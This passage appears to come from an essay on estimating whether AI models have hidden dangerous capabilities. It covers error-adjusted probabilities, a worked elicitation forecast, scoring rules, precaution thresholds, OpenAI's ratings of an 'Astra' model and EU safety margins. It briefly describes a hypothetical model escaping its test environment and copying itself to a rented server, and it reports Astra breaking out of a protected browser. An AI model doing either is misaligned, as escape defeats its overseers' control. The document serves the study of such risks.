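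### The chance that the analysis is wrong

The whole analysis could still rest on a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion has really estimated the risk if its own argument is sound. Let X be the event and A the hypothesis that the argument is sound. The probability of the event is then an average over both cases:

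P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the report's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. This possibility adds a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, which makes the total risk about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the report's argument would most likely have been flawed.

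A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is probably too low an estimate for most arguments. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and most flawed papers are never retracted. They also discuss a safety report that bounded the risk of RHIC, an American particle collider, producing a form of matter that could consume the Earth. The report's argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%, while the calculated risk was below two in a billion per year.

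That argument did contain a flaw, which no one noticed until the collider had run for five years. The report had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been alive to observe the alternative. But the researchers who corrected this put the risk from colliders even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. An unsound argument can have a true conclusion, so P(X | not A) matters as much as the chance of a flaw.

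*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which a physicist put the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider even lower, below 10⁻⁴⁰. Almost any chance of a mistake in the physics would be larger than that, so we can learn little from it about how safe the collider is.

The formula also applies to its inventors' own argument. One of their examples of a flawed model is Castle Bravo, for which they give the lithium explanation that scientists at Los Alamos have since rejected. They allow for errors in their argument, and calculate that even if the argument had a 90% chance of being wrong, a report's estimate of one in a billion should still rise to about one in ten million.

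A flaw in a report's analysis could also mean that the event is less likely than the report claims, as Ord and colleagues accept in general. Allowing for flaws raises a tiny estimate only because nearly any other figure would be higher, and it likewise lowers an estimate close to 100%. It hardly changes an estimate in the middle. Evaluators' estimates of hidden ability are often in the middle, so the flawed-analysis formula usually matters less to them than to physicists.

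### A worked example

In this invented example, a model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and an evaluator wants to estimate the probability that better elicitation will raise this to 50% within a year. She finds 20 comparable results, each of which someone spent a year trying to improve. Two rose by 30 percentage points or more, so her starting estimate is (2 + 1) / (20 + 2), or about 14%.

She gives a 5% chance that the comparison is misleading, perhaps because newer models respond differently to elicitation. In that case she has no idea what will happen, so she gives the rise a 50% chance. Her overall estimate is 0.95 × 13.6% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 15%.

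The table changes one input at a time:

| Change | Estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| No reserve | 14% |
| Reserve of 20% | 21% |
| 10% chance of the rise if the comparison is misleading | 13% |
| 90% chance of the rise if the comparison is misleading | 17% |
| 0 of 20 comparable results rose enough | 7% |
| 5 of 20 rose enough | 28% |
| She counts only the 6 results with small budgets (2 rose enough) | 38% |
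| She counts only the 14 results with large budgets (none rose enough) | 8% |

The last two rows use the same 20 results. If both large rises came from models that testers had first run on small budgets, the evaluator needs to know whether her own test also used a small budget. The answer changes her estimate by 30 points, while removing the reserve changes it by less than two. Spending an afternoon comparing test budgets would therefore help her more than arguing at length about unknown unknowns.

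With only 20 results, chance could also have shifted the estimate considerably. Under the assumptions behind Laplace's rule, there is a 90% chance that the underlying rate of such rises is between about 4% and 27%. The evaluator can still use 15% for a single decision, but she should report the range so that nobody mistakes 15% for a precise measurement.

A reserve matters much more when the main estimate is small. If none of 1,000 comparable results had risen by 30 points, Laplace's rule would give 0.1%, and the same reserve would raise the answer to 2.6%. Nearly all of that would come from two guesses, the 5% and the 50%. She should then replace the 50% with a figure she can defend, such as how often scores rise that much across all kinds of tests.

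### Recording, re-testing and scoring

The evaluator should write down her forecast and reasons before the re-test, since people who know an outcome tend to misremember what they expected. Ideally she would forecast for many models and then choose at random which to re-test. If she re-tests only the models she already suspects, she will find more hidden ability than is typical.

The Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, gives her 15% a penalty of 0.72 if the model reaches 50% and 0.02 if it doesn't. The score rewards honesty. If the true chance is p and she states q, her expected score is

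p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Her forecast q doesn't affect the term p(1 − p), and the other term is smallest when q equals p. With a true chance of 15%, stating 15% gives an expected score of 0.128. Stating 50% to be safe gives 0.25, and stating 0% gives 0.15.

To find out whether her estimates tend to be too low, she should also compare her average forecast with how often the events happened. This takes more cases than she may expect. If she gives 20 models a 15% chance each and six reach the target, the frequency is twice her forecast. But a calibrated forecaster would see six or more successes about 7% of the time, even if the outcomes were independent. With 100 models and 30 successes, luck would be a very unlikely explanation.

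The Brier score is a poor way to judge forecasts of rare dangers. If an event has a 1% chance of happening, the expected score is 0.0100 for a forecast of 0% and 0.0099 for a forecast of 1%. A logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates the two forecasts better, because a forecast of 0% gets an infinite penalty if the event occurs. Neither score reflects how much damage a wrong forecast does.

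### Guarding against the opposite error

A procedure for finding hidden abilities can also lead evaluators to credit a model with abilities it lacks, and vivid scenarios are one cause. Suppose someone describes a model that breaks out of its test environment, rents a server and copies itself there. If the break-out has a 50% chance, renting the server a 40% chance after that, and copying itself a 30% chance after both, the whole scenario has a 6% chance. Each added detail makes the scenario easier to picture but less likely, so the evaluator should write down a probability for every step.

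Another cause is a claim that no test could count against, such as "nobody has found the right prompt yet". The evaluator can avoid this by deciding before testing how much a failure would change her mind.

Suppose an independent team starts early in the year with a new harness and has a 70% chance of getting the model to 50% if anyone can do so by the deadline. If the team fails, the failed-test formula lowers her estimate from 15% to about 5%. Her reserve should also shrink, from 5% to about 3.6%, because the team was more likely to succeed if the comparison was misleading. If another team with unrelated methods and the same 70% chance also fails, her estimate falls further, to 1.6%.

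These figures assume that the two teams don't share a weakness. If the 30% chance of a miss comes entirely from a flaw that affects both teams, the second failure adds no evidence and the estimate stays at 5%. Ord and colleagues similarly argue that a new safety argument can't remove the chance of error, but reduces it if the new argument doesn't depend on the same assumptions as the old one. An evaluator whose reserve never shrinks, whatever the tests find, has probably stopped using the evidence.

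### When a precaution is worth its cost

A 15% chance means the model probably won't reach 50%, but it may still justify a precaution. If a precaution averts a loss 20 times its cost, it is worth taking whenever the probability of that loss is above 1/20, or 5%. At 15%, it saves three times its cost on average.

The "loss of 20" has to be the average loss if the model has the ability, including cases in which nobody misuses it. A one-in-ten chance of a disaster that causes a loss of 200 counts as 20. If the precaution prevents only half of this average loss, it averts 10, and the threshold rises to 10%.

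Precautions therefore have different probability thresholds. Against the same loss of 20, extra monitoring at a cost of 0.2 is worthwhile above 1%, while cancelling a release at a cost of 10 is worthwhile only above 50%. An evaluator who puts the probability at 15% can recommend monitoring and restricted access without recommending cancellation, so she has no reason to exaggerate. If she reports 40% to be on the safe side, her forecasts will score badly, and if the company then adds its own margin, nobody will know how cautious the decision is.

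*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends acting on modest probabilities when the stakes are high, using the example of the engineers who warned NASA before the Challenger disaster. It argues that this doesn't require objective probabilities, since the engineers had no large statistical trials and people managing risks often have to rely on imprecise, disputed expert judgement because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reason for an evaluator to use rough numbers, but not to trust them. When the estimate could reasonably be anywhere from 4% to 27% and the threshold for taking a precaution is 5%, most of the range favours the precaution. If the threshold were 15%, it would make sense to run another test first.

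### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, rates models by how much harm they could enable. A model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

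OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. Although the evidence was preliminary, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of it as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the pause could delay the release.

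Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers might have leaked, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer.

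Acting before the evidence was complete gave OpenAI almost four weeks of extra protection for a model that turned out to need it. But one success can't show that such warnings are well calibrated, since a company that issued one for every new model would eventually be right. "Cannot rule out" is also true of any probability above zero. If OpenAI had written "60%", readers could have compared that figure with its cost-benefit threshold and scored it along with the company's later forecasts.

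A precautionary rating can also mislead people who read it as a measurement. In February 2026, OpenAI deployed the first model that it treated as "High" for cybersecurity, one level below Critical. It chose that rating as a precaution. Treating a model as High means that the company has decided to apply the safeguards for that level, perhaps when the probability that the model has reached it is well below 50%. Such a rating is therefore weaker evidence than a test result about whether forecasters underestimated AI.

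The definitions may also change. On 18 August, Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

### Safety margins in the EU code

Under the EU code, developers divide each serious risk into tiers defined by what a model can do, and decide whether the risk is acceptable after including a "safety margin". The margin has to allow for "under-elicitation", the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", improvements after the test, and safeguards that fail. Developers must explain the margin to the EU's AI Office and state when their reasons for going ahead would no longer hold. Their elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could do.

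These are close to the steps in the evaluator's procedure, but the code requires only that the margin be "appropriate" and gives no number. This is understandable, since a margin of 10 points might be generous for short factual questions and far too small for hacking tasks. But without a number, two developers could choose very different margins and both claim to comply. METR (2025) has published a template based mainly on the code, but warns that it doesn't believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

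The worked example shows how a developer could quantify the margin and how much data that would take. Suppose the line is 50% on the hacking tasks, and the developer accepts at most a 5% chance that someone will get a released model across it within a year. A model that scores 20% has a margin of 30 points, but the estimated chance of a rise that large was 15%. Even if none of the 20 comparable results had risen that much, the estimate would still be 7%. With the same reserve, the developer would need at least 37 comparable results with no such rise to get below 5%. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart wrote that no track records yet existed for forecasts based on capability tests, so few developers are likely to have that many results.

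The code also lets developers do less testing on a model that scores no higher than one they have already accepted as safe. They have to allow for measurement error here too. But if the same poor harness held down both scores, the comparison could hide a large difference between the two models.

OpenAI has since proposed a measure that a poor harness can't lower. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, the company wants to set limits on AI using mainly perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The two settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the puzzle games didn't change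 the model, so its perplexity would have stayed the same. A limit on perplexity would therefore still need a margin for gains from better elicitation.

The people who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter recommended reviewing it about every two years, so developers should check the current wording before relying on it.

### The case against acting on doubt

Precautions have serious drawbacks, some of which affect people who pose no danger. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. Fortune (2026) reports that only a handful of partners would get Astra's most advanced security abilities, although OpenAI regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges the limits will stop some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses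 in their own systems. A developer that takes precautions may also fall behind competitors that don't, and OpenAI says its own pauses had this effect.

The calculation should include these harms to defenders, because people who leave them out will restrict too many models. Suppose restricting a model leaves its developer worse off by 1 and defenders worse off by 2. Against a loss of 20, including the harm to defenders raises the threshold for restriction from 5% to 15%, which is about the probability given by the evaluator in the worked example.

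A more basic objection is that if small probabilities of enormous losses justify precautions, they might justify banning almost anything. Ord and colleagues consider the worry that dropping a pencil could destroy the world. They reply that without any plausible way for this to happen, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

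Both replies are reasonable, but they don't settle cases like Astra's. A powerful hacking model could plausibly do harm, as could withholding it, so nobody can assume that the risks cancel. Even if some AI disaster is highly probable, that doesn't mean a particular model has a particular hidden ability.

The hardest problem for precautionary rules is deciding when doubt is no longer a reason to hold a system back. Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators could halt the development of high-risk systems unless the assumptions behind the tests very probably hold. They say nobody currently knows how to justify the assumption that testers have brought out everything a model could do on its own. Under a strict reading, the halt would continue no matter how many tests the model went through without showing a dangerous capability. They might accept that result, given the catastrophes they have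 in mind, but then the tests could only count against a release.

A developer can keep a precaution from becoming permanent by deciding in advance what would end it. With a threshold of 5%, the evaluator in the worked example could announce that the restriction will end if two independent teams both fail to get the model to 50%, because her estimate would then be 1.6%. If she thinks the teams might share a flaw, and that this would keep her estimate at 5% even after both fail, she should say that too. The developer would then know that repeating the same kind of test won't lift the restriction, and could pay for a different kind.
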